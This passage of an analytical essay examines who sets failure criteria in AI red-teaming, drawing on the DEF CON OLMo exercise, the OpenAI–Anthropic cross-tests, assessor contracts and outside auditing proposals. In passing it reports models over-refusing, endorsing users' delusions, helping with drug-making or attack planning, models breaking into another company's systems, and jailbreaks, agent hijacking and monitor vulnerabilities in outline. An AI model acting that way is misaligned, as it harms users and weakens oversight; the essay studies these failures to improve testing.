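One public exercise tried to avoid such arguments by judging a model against its own documentation. At DEF CON in August 2024, 495 people attacked OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, a second model meant to filter out harmful requests and answers. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) describe the event from the developer's side, since most of them worked for the institute or its partner, UL Research Institutes.

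In DEF CON's generative AI red-teaming challenge, a flaw was unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". Participants had to compare the model with its model card, which states what a model is for and how it performs on tests. One winner explains in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* that participants had to make the model statistically more likely to respond inappropriately than the card indicated.

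A panel from the two institutes judged the reports, so the model's developer helped decide which ones to accept. The panel's rubric covered whether the problem was significant, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it violated the documentation. Software logged every prompt and answer, which stopped participants from reporting only the attempts that worked. Volunteers helped participants argue their cases, and the event's organisers heard appeals.

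Participants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review, usually because they gave a single example of a known kind of failure. In network security, one working break-in is enough to count as a failure. A different standard is needed for a filter that everyone expects to miss some harmful requests. Suppose a developer promises in a model card that the filter stops 95% of harmful requests. One request getting through is consistent with that promise, but if someone disguises a hundred requests with the same trick and sixty get through, the developer has left something important out of the card.

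The panel changed its criteria during the event. On the first day it began to pay $50 for interesting single prompts and kept $500 for systematic failures. People could then mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each, so at the end of the day the panel stopped paying for single jailbreaks. One security engineer was annoyed when the panel rejected his single prompts, and again when it withdrew the $50 reward for jailbreaks. But he kept going and earned $2,350, including two $500 awards and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work. A participant who won the same amount writes on the AI Village site that a solid case took at least 100 different prompts.

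Even with the model card, the panel still had to judge what was harmful. McGregor and colleagues recount that some answers were harmful only if the user had bad intentions, and that others, such as certain pictures of religious figures, were taboo in one culture and celebrated in another. The panel also found during the event that the filter was more permissive than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system only instructed OLMo to refuse, instead of sending a refusal itself. Many of the reports therefore reflected how the organisers had connected the two models.

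One policy researcher reported that OLMo readily gave legal advice when asked, and that some of it was wrong or invented. The model card could be read as supporting this use, but other documentation, which participants hadn't seen, ruled it out. The panel accepted the report and rewrote the card to exclude legal advice.

### When the developer can rewrite the standard

That repair exposes a weakness in the method. OLMo could still give the same invented advice, but anyone who reported it could no longer point to a violation of the card. McGregor and colleagues call this approach denylisting, in which a developer allows every use by default and disclaims the ones that turn out to be unsafe. They still expect the new wording to prevent some harm, because responsible users will heed it. Lawyers had already filed court papers citing cases invented by other chatbots.

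A developer can also leave its intentions unstated from the start. McGregor and colleagues point out that nobody can show a violation of a purpose the developer never stated, and that test scores alone are not a statement of purpose. The organisers had made OLMo's model card claim more than any model could deliver, so that participants would have plenty to attack. A company with a product to protect has an incentive to claim little. Anthropic's documentation had already warned of the data theft that Rehberger reported, so on a strict reading he had nothing to report. Anthropic eventually accepted his report anyway, which shows that a warning need not excuse the behaviour it describes.

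One remedy is allowlisting, in which the developer names the uses it supports and everything else counts as unsupported. The maker of the medicines chatbot would have to state that the chatbot answers questions about children's doses, and the wrong dose would then clearly violate that statement. McGregor and colleagues think the best system probably combines the two approaches. A company that sells a chatbot for one purpose can hardly disclaim that purpose, but the maker of a general-purpose model can disclaim many uses and lose few customers, even if people keep using the model in those ways.

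One of the exercise's own rules may be a better remedy. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, the panel's guide for the event, offered a bounty for any report that led to a change in the documentation, so participants could win by showing that the card had left something out. The guide suggested that they choose a use, such as planning a scuba dive, and measure where the model was unsafe, or look for groups that existing tests ignored, such as the Māori. Under that rule, a vaguer card gives participants more to find. But the panel has to decide which omissions matter without guidance from the card.

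McGregor and colleagues also recommend that a developer with nobody qualified to judge reports about a use consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it. That would be prudent for a small team, but in medicine it would cause many wrongful refusals.

### Permission to publish

A researcher who disagrees with a company's verdict can take the case to the public, as Rehberger did, but third-party assessors who test a model before its release often can't. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with such assessors. Under these terms, assessors may use their work for research and academic publication if the use is noncommercial and reveals no confidential information without permission. They must also submit the work to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing" before publishing anything.

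The definition of confidential information is broad, covering unreleased models and their outputs, what the assessor discovers by using them, and the terms of the agreement itself. The excerpts seem to come from more than one contract. A less restrictive one allows researchers to publish noncommercial work without approval if it is based on the public version of a model, and it lifts confidentiality after two years for anything that isn't a trade secret.

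OpenAI says it reviews assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, which are both legitimate concerns. Some assessors see models with their safeguards removed or read a model's private reasoning, so a careless report could reveal trade secrets. OpenAI names three organisations that have published after such a review (METR, Apollo Research and Irregular) and says it never makes payment depend on the results.

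But the published clauses don't limit OpenAI to those two grounds for refusal. Accuracy is also a flexible ground when the dispute is about what counts as a failure. If an assessor writes that a safeguard failed and OpenAI believes the output was harmless, OpenAI could sincerely call the assessor's claim inaccurate. Readers can't tell from the list of published reports whether this has happened, because a report that OpenAI refused to approve wouldn't be on it. A narrower clause would let OpenAI remove secrets and attach a reply, but not block an assessor's conclusion.

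### A common form and a shared centre

AI researchers have proposed taking part of this process away from individual companies. At the 2024 workshop that Stanford HAI summarised, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, a former penetration tester, said that penetration testing had rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when, but that for AI flaws he mostly wrote a paper and posted it online. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented coordinated flaw disclosure, the framework that the OLMo exercise had tried out. It calls for fuller model cards, a process for settling disputes, and a scope that changes as new uses of AI become common. A changing scope could stop a developer from disclaiming a use that millions of people have already adopted.

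*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a more detailed proposal that they and 32 others made in 2025. Researchers would fill in a standard report with the system, the time, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it and the policies it violates. For bad outputs, they would add how often these appear. The form would save triage teams a lot of work, but asking which policies were violated again ties the report to the developer's own rules. The father, for example, could describe the wrong dose precisely and still not know which policy it broke.

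A new Disclosure Coordination Center would receive the reports and pass them to every company affected. Longpre and Appel stress that a flaw in one model often exists in similar ones, and that researchers tend to tell only one developer or nobody. FireTail's attack, for example, worked on systems from three companies. The proposal also asks developers to promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules (a safe harbour) and to offer bounties that cover safety as well as security.

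Under the companies' 2026 rules, OpenAI now pays for reports of some safety problems that don't qualify as security flaws, and Anthropic has a programme for cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic also promises not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith, though it alone judges whether they do. The promise covers vulnerability research under a policy that excludes jailbreaks. For most content problems other than cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic still takes reports by email. Longpre and Appel had criticised that arrangement because it gives researchers no way to report anonymously and follow the case until the company fixes the flaw.

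None of the four bounty programmes sends reports through a shared centre. Microsoft tells researchers who find a flaw in an OpenAI model to report it to OpenAI, so researchers have to work out whose flaw it is. A shared centre could do that for them, and could record the reports that companies reject. But as Longpre and Appel describe the proposal, the centre passes each report on, and the receiving company can still reply that the behaviour is not a failure.

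## Does letting the tested party choose the criteria narrow the findings?

A company that tells testers what to look for, and then rules on the reports they send back, has two chances to keep a failure out of the results. The argument that this narrows the findings has four premises:

1. Testers mostly find what someone has told them to look for.
2. The company under test gains if testers report fewer failures, or ones that are cheaper to fix.
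3. The company controls the failure criterion.
4. Nobody else finds what the criterion leaves out.

If all four are true, red-teamers find a narrower range of failures than they would under someone else's criterion. The comparison matters because every criterion narrows a test, whoever writes it.

### Three reasons for the same gap

Suppose the company behind the medicines chatbot publishes a red-teaming report that doesn't mention wrong doses. Readers can't tell from the report why they were left out. Perhaps managers knew that the chatbot sometimes confused pounds with kilograms, and kept dosing off the list because retraining would be expensive. Perhaps nobody thought of a parent who gives a child's weight in pounds. Or perhaps the team thought of it but decided to spend its time on poisoning instructions, which it considered worse.

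A company may narrow the criterion deliberately because it gains from the gap. The gap may also come from a blind spot, which can hurt the company as well as the child, or from an honest choice of priorities that the team would defend if asked. Having someone else write the criterion would deal with deliberate narrowing, but it would fix a blind spot only if the new author knew something the company didn't. An outside body with the same budget would also have to set priorities, and that would leave gaps too.

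Some experimental evidence supports the premise that testers find what they look for. When Feffer, Qian and colleagues ran simulated attacks, naming a different area of harm affected the results nearly as much as switching to a different model. Simulated attackers probably follow a brief more literally than people do. A penetration tester like Jake Williams reports flaws he notices outside his scope, but he is unlikely to notice any in parts of the system he never visits.

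### Auditors who depended on the factories

A tested party's interests can distort findings, and there is good evidence of this from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there that are likely to pollute heavily must have their emissions audited every year, and since 1996 they have hired and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

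The sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new auditing system. They assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random and paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year. The other plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was too little to cover proper measurements. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the colleges'.

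Under the old system, auditors had evidently invented many of their readings. For particles in boiler smoke, 7% of the auditors' readings were above the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% in the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants.

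Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants that weren't paying them. So the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest firms. The old system also had strict safeguards on paper. The regulator could revoke auditors' certificates for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

The experiment changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, but not the pollution limits. It therefore supports the premise that the tested party's interests can affect the findings, but provides little evidence about who should write the standard. Plant owners needed false readings to pass because they couldn't raise the legal limit, but a company that writes its own criterion can get a clean result without them. The new system also wouldn't have exposed a plant discharging a poison missing from the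 list of pollutants.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed, and they warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Even if AI developers stopped choosing and paying their outside assessors, the repeat readings would be hard to copy, because two careful readers of a chatbot's story about nurses may honestly disagree, whereas two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers.

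### Employers who decide whether the law applies

New York City's Local Law 144 specifies what auditors of hiring software must measure but leaves employers to judge whether they need an audit. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants have needed a yearly independent audit of those tools for race and gender bias. They must publish the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

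The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same software when only one needs an audit. People outside the company can't easily check how much weight a hiring manager gives the score.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audits from 391 employers. Only 18 had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. But the students couldn't say that the others had broken the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use automated hiring software, might have decided that the law didn't cover it, or might have commissioned an audit and not published it. The study calls this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. A red-teaming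 report that lists no failures in medical advice is just as ambiguous.

New York's employers also had a reason to hold back bad results. Auditors compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.7, and US employers commonly treat anything below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 might well risk a fine rather than post the audit, because the city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year, by the study's estimate, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. Employers may have withheld worse results, but the tools may also have been that even-handed, since the law sets no pass mark and vendors design for the 0.8 threshold anyway.

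The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was supposed to catch what employers left out. The law gave it no power to look for violations, so enforcement depended on complaints, and applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. The state's Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed the department's work in December 2025 and found its enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that state auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the department had found one.

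The department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or didn't post an audit, according to the Comptroller's notice, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. The department therefore mostly saw what employers chose to show it. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to do better. A later state audit dealt with a similar weakness in the city government's own use of AI, where the city relied on its agencies to report which tools they had. In Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), a city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools.

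The city and state officials applied the same law, so the difference between one violation and 17 probably reflects how hard each of them looked. An outside enforcer can therefore still miss most violations. The New York evidence doesn't show how many biased tools escaped an audit, though, because the employers' discretion prevents anyone from counting them.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

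In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models and published the results that August. Each also reported how its own models did, which gave outsiders a rare chance to compare two developers' criteria on largely the same models. The models, which included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now obsolete.

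The two sets of tests produced different results for o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) took 60 questions on subjects its policies prohibit and disguised each one in about 20 ways, such as by translating or encoding it. o4-mini was among the most resistant models on this test. Anthropic used AI agents to hold long simulated conversations with the models. According to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, o4-mini was "much more willing" than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with misuse such as making drugs or planning a terrorist attack, often when the user did little more than ask.

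Both results can be right, because a model may recognise a disguised request and still help somebody who asks openly in a setting that seems to permit it. A customer who saw only OpenAI's result would have put o4-mini among the safest models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* similarly listed o4-mini among the models that both companies had found resistant to jailbreaks.

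The companies also disagreed about whose models refused too much. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, which asked trivia questions without allowing a web search, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI credited them with avoiding mistakes but thought so many refusals made them less useful. In Anthropic's tests, which used strange and difficult situations, o3 had the highest rate of inappropriate refusals, at about 4% of some extreme cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's rate was under 1%. Either company's models could have looked worse in a report on "over-refusal," depending on which kind of refusal it covered.

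Some of OpenAI's verdicts are open to dispute. One of its test questions asked which tactics had been most effective for promoting racism in the past. The two Claude models listed tactics such as segregation laws and propaganda, and added that understanding them helps people resist racism. OpenAI presents these answers as failures because the question was a disguised request for tactics to use now, but a history teacher might give the same answers to a class.

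OpenAI rejected some of its automatic grader's verdicts. In one test, a landlord who despised babies and disabled people asked what to tell applicants instead of the truth. Claude Opus 4 replied with lawful grounds for screening tenants, such as credit history, and stressed that the landlord had to apply them to everyone equally. The grader marked this as a failure, but OpenAI's staff disagreed. The grader made such mistakes on every model, but more often on the Claude models, because it handled tactful refusals worse than blunt ones. OpenAI attributes most of its reasoning models' apparent lead over the Claude models on this test to grading errors. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to score its own tests, which may also have introduced bias.

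Each company also looked for things the other did not. OpenAI acknowledged that some of Anthropic's tests, such as those on whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", went beyond the areas OpenAI prioritised internally. Anthropic found that some models, most often Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, came to endorse the delusions of simulated users. OpenAI ran four groups of tests on the Claude models, and none covered flattery or delusion, though OpenAI was already working on flattery in its own models.

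Each company's tests produced some results that favored the other's models. On Anthropic's tests, o3 scored as better aligned than Claude Opus 4 in most respects. On OpenAI's tests, the Claude models were the best at sticking to an operator's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it. Blind spots and different priorities explain these results much better than the companies deliberately narrowing their tests to make themselves look good, at least for the tests they agreed to share.

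The exercise can't show how much of the disagreement came from the criteria, because the companies also used different prompts, graders and simulated settings. OpenAI had found many of its test conversations by attacking its own models, so those tests might miss weaknesses peculiar to Claude. Anthropic's set-up may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions, and eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* quotes Anthropic's researchers calling the science of such tests "new and far from mature".

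### How much control the author of a policy has

The company being tested often does control the wording of the criterion. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed that position between 2024 and 2026. A red team that grades answers against such a policy may have to count help with a military task as a violation one year and a good answer the next, even if the model hasn't changed.

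However, a company that controls the wording of the criteria doesn't fully control the verdicts. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that forced models to choose between principles in the developers' written guidelines. They found thousands of cases where the guidelines contradicted themselves or allowed more than one reading.

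A clear rule can also count a good response as a failure. In one of OpenAI's tests, system instructions required the models to speak only in poems, and then a simulated user described a friend who seemed to be having a severe allergic reaction. Every model dropped the poetry and gave plain medical advice. The test recorded this as a failure to follow instructions, though OpenAI considers it a success.

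### What developers lose when testers miss something

An obvious weakness in the premise about the company's gain is that developers also suffer from failures they miss. A flaw that testers overlook can lead to a theft, a lawsuit or a scandal after release, when it costs more to fix.

OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, and CAISI found two security flaws in it. CAISI's testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other defences would block them. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning about them.

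The case also shows that a broad objective can add to the findings. CAISI's team was looking for any way in and had experts in both software security and model behaviour. Testers might have dismissed these two flaws as harmless if they had considered only ordinary software flaws, or never found them if they had considered only the model's behaviour.

But anyone would count a stranger taking over a customer's session as a failure, and OpenAI could repair the flaws quickly. The episode is weaker evidence about failures that are hard to fix or that some customers like. A chatbot that agrees with everything a lonely user says may be popular, and training it to disagree takes longer than patching a flaw. The public account of CAISI's test also comes from OpenAI, which has little reason to publicise a finding it ignored.

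A developer's own interest is probably a better safeguard against theft than against slow, scattered harms, because that interest depends on who bears the harm and whether anyone can trace it. If a hijacked agent empties a customer's bank account, the customer will complain to OpenAI. If a chatbot gives a slightly wrong dose to one child in ten thousand, most parents will never connect the illness with the answer, and the developer may never hear of it. Gujarat's factories were in a similar position, because much of the harm from their smoke fell on other people.

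Another objection is that a narrow target allows a deeper search, as Arce argued about penetration tests. The UK AI Security Institute spent months on OpenAI's biological safeguards alone. Towards the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that got past every safeguard, and they set off many of OpenAI's alarms in the process. If they had spread that time across OpenAI's whole usage policy, they would probably have found more kinds of failure but fewer of the difficult ones. For a harm as grave as a biological attack, that would be a bad trade. But even if narrower findings are sometimes worth accepting, it doesn't follow that the developer should pick the target.

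Everyone who might write a criterion has interests. The Future of Life Institute, which grades developers on its own scale, also campaigns for tighter limits on AI. Anthropic (2026) tested its own models and those of five competitors for four kinds of failure that it had defined. A government tester may care more about weapons than about rude or biased answers. But their interests differ, so if a developer underrates slow harms and an advocacy group overrates spectacular ones, the two together should miss less than either would alone.

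### Who else is looking

These examples suggest that outsiders sometimes find failures that the tested party's criterion leaves out. Reuters got Meta to change its rules on romantic conversations with children, and Johann Rehberger got Anthropic to accept a report it had closed. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are also expanding their work with outside evaluators, though people question both the science and the evaluators' independence. The two companies later came close to another agreement to test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*.

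A weaker version of the premise is more plausible. Outside correction is patchy, much of it depends on the developers' consent, and some of it rests on their assumptions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how government testers built their own simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, using a testing framework from Anthropic called Petri, which they adapted for their purposes. Starting from a developer's software saves effort and lets others check the work, but testers may also adopt some of the developer's ideas about what to look for.

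Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning an AI safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A common standard would stop a single company from quietly lowering its own, but it wouldn't help with a harm that all three overlook or would rather not count.

### What a direct test would look like

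A proper experiment would hold the model and the effort constant and change only the criterion. Researchers could freeze one version of a chatbot, recruit 60 testers of similar skill, and assign them at random to two groups. One group would get the developer's definition of failure, and the other a definition written by outsiders, such as pharmacists, teachers and parents. Both would have the same hours, pay, tools and access. The researchers would then pool the conversations, remove anything that showed which group they came from, and have judges grade every conversation under both definitions.

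The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Testers' instructions | Failures under the developer's definition | Failures under the outsiders' definition |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's definition | 80 | 50 |
| Outsiders' definition | 45 | 110 |

The top row shows the effect of judging, because the same conversations contain 80 failures under the developer's definition and 50 under the outsiders' definition. The right-hand column shows the effect of searching. Testers with the outsiders' instructions found 110 of the failures that outsiders care about, while testers with the developer's instructions found only 50. If they had found 105, the developer's instructions would have barely limited the search, and another reader could have recovered the failures missed under the developer's definition by regrading the same conversations. But regrading can't recover the 60 they missed,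 because they never had the conversations that contained those failures.

The left-hand column shows that switching to the outsiders' instructions led testers to miss nearly half of the failures that the developer cares about. Some of those might be the most dangerous ones. A separate panel would therefore have to rate how serious each failure was, without knowing who had found it or under which definition it counted. Otherwise a test that found many trivial failures would look better than one that found a few serious ones.

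A third group could work without a definition of failure and report anything that seemed wrong. If that group found the widest range of serious failures, the problem would be having a list, whoever wrote it. The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with several models and several panels of outsiders, since one panel of pharmacists might be unusually good at thinking of dosing errors.

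Existing studies have done parts of this. Wan and colleagues had different judges grade the same answers, which covers the effect of judging. Feffer, Qian and colleagues varied the instructions given to simulated attackers, which covers some of the effect of searching. A full version would work best with the developer's internal grading guide. Most developers keep these guides private, but researchers could start with a published usage policy.

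Even a full version wouldn't reveal why the developer's definition left something out. To learn that, investigators would need the company's records, such as a memo proposing tests of children's doses and the reply rejecting it.

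## Independent testers and independent criteria

Companies, legislators and researchers have all proposed outside testers as a remedy for developers setting their own tests. But a tester can be independent in some ways and not in others. In the Gujarat experiment, researchers stopped the factories from choosing and paying their auditors but did not change the pollution limits. An AI tester can likewise be chosen and paid by someone other than the developer and still use the developer's criteria for failure.

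### Five kinds of independence

To find out how independent a test is, a reader needs to ask five questions about it:

- Who chooses the tester?
- Who pays?
- Who sets the failure criterion?
- Who judges whether an answer meets it?
- Who decides what the tester may publish?

The table scores four kinds of tester on how free they are from the developer's control. The scores are rough because contracts differ and few are public. They describe usual arrangements in late 2026.

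| Tester | Choice | Payment | Criterion | Judging | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors under contract | No: the developer invites them | Partly: the developer pays some of them | Partly: they use their own methods within an agreed scope | Mostly | Partly: the developer reviews drafts |
| Government institutes | Partly: they need the developer's consent for early access | Yes: taxpayers pay | Partly: some tests use the developer's policy | Yes | Partly: they hold the developer's secrets |
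| Licensed verification organisations | Partly: the state licenses them, but the developer usually picks one | No: the developer usually pays | Mostly, if the state sets the standard | Yes | Unsettled: proposals differ |
| Unsolicited researchers | Yes | Yes, unless they live on bounties | Yes | Yes in their own papers, no in a bounty | Mostly: bounty rules can delay them |

Unsolicited researchers are the most independent testers, but they also have the least access. Anyone can ask a public chatbot about paracetamol, apply any definition of failure and post the results. Nobody can do that with a model the company hasn't released, or with agents it uses only internally. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed verification, points out in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that an evaluator's access shapes the whole method. By controlling access, a developer can therefore influence a test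 even if it neither pays for nor reviews it.

### An outside tester with someone else's definition

When the UK AI Security Institute attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards, it had its own staff and budget but used OpenAI's definition of misuse. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) fear that this could become normal, and that a whole system of evaluation could look independent while working "largely on developers' terms".

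The same thing can happen between governments. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studies three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, and helped with the cybersecurity analysis. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the published record doesn't show Kenya running any of the models.

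Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority over a test's design. People with content authority contribute tasks, data or languages. People with framework authority decide what counts as harm, which automated scorers to use and how to analyse the results. Suppose the company behind the medicines chatbot hires ten outside pharmacists to write 500 questions about children's doses. If the company then scores the answers with software that detects only toxic language and poisoning instructions, the pharmacists have content authority, but answers that give the wrong dose still pass.

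Framework authority isn't enough either. Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed their own tests were at most partly independent if they didn't control the computers, funding or model access. The company could let the pharmacists write the scoring rule and then cut off their access after a bad report, so they might get to use the rule only once.

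Developers often want outsiders to check a claim they have already made. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessment can confirm a developer's evaluations or claims, add independent methods, and bring in extra expertise. Confirmation is useful because a developer's claim may be false. But the developer has chosen the claim, so checking it can miss other failures. For example, an assessor who confirms that a chatbot refuses to help poisoners has not tested how it handles pounds and kilograms.

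OpenAI also invites specialists to try its models on real tasks from their work. A pharmacist might well come across the father's problem, since parents often give weights in pounds. OpenAI uses the specialists' findings in its own assessment, so it decides how much they matter.

### OpenAI's terms for outside assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI published a document on what it wants from outside assessors. Its author, Lama Ahmad, leads the company's work with external safety experts. The document sets out four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work, according to *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* (Constantin, 2026). Ahmad writes that access should let assessors challenge OpenAI's assumptions, "identify risks we may have missed" and reach their own conclusions.

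Under the plan, a safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that can be tested with evidence, and it should state the risks and conditions it covers. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. Assessors would examine the safety cases, checking whether the evidence holds up, whether staff kept to the conditions, and whether training rewards deception. They would also examine the safeguards, including whether they withstand jailbreaks and keep the model from giving attackers significant help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

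An assessor invited to find missed risks can do more than confirm a safety case. An assessor who thinks wrong medical doses are its biggest gap, for example, may say so. But whether they get the time, data and staff to investigate depends on the agreed scope. OpenAI is also still writing the standard for a good safety case. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offers initial guidelines and calls safety cases an "aspirational north star".

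Under the principles, developers get time to fix problems before assessors publish, and may request redactions. A delay protects users if a report describes a working attack, but it matters less if the report says the developer's definition of harm is too narrow, because an attacker can't do much with that. The effect of a right to request redactions depends on who can refuse the request. Under some of OpenAI's 2025 contracts, publication required OpenAI's written approval.

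The first test of these ideas came in November, when OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as "embedded assessors" with access to its internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for scoping, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

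OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That is a fair defence of a pilot, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more. The limits on conversation matter a great deal for the failure criterion, because if someone at the medicines company once proposed testing children's doses and a manager said no, an assessor is most likely to hear about it from a colleague at lunch. Von Arx similarly says that employees "help you find your blind spots".

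Earlier visits show how much testers can gain from access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, but they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

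Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information, but the assessor would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction affected the conclusions. They also recommend giving assessors any information they request unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. Their first priorities are the monitoring, security and alignment of AI systems that developers use internally. These areas involve serious risks that are hard to study from outside, but they don't cover ordinary uses of a product, such as a customer's question about syrup.

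### Ties between assessors and developers

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want assessors who are not owned by frontier AI companies, have no other significant business with them, and receive no payment that depends on the findings. Assessors should also keep their funding even if their conclusions are unflattering, and developers should not retaliate against them for choosing reasonable methods. The Forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, also covers the criteria for failure, since it includes the assessor's freedom to decide scope, methods and how to present results.

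Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, thinks the standard's rules on conflicts of interest have many gaps. One question on the AEF-1 checklist is whether any of the evaluation staff *simultaneously* work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by comparison, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 involved an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist answer was still "No". METR disclosed the talks itself, and Bak-Coleman cites that disclosure, but the form hadn't required it.

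He also notes that AEF-1 requires assessors to disclose any stake that a competitor of the assessed company holds in them, but doesn't expressly bar that competitor from controlling them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

A strict rule could easily close these holes on paper, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models, and many of them have worked for the developers. A four-year ban on former employees would exclude some of the people who know best where to look for failures. Requiring disclosure, and recusal in the worst cases, seems better for now.

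Stricter rules on money would not make the criterion independent either. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning about an ideological "monoculture", in which assessors and developers share social circles and ideas about which AI risks matter. An assessor who has never taken money from a developer may still have learned from the same colleagues that the important risks are weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That assessor would draw up much the same list as the company, and a conflict-of-interest form would not reveal the shared influence.

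### How sure an auditor can be

Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits. In an interview quoted by The Decoder, he said of AI companies, "They kind of write their own rules." *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to describe how much confidence an audit of a company's safety and security practices can support. It recommends AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal.

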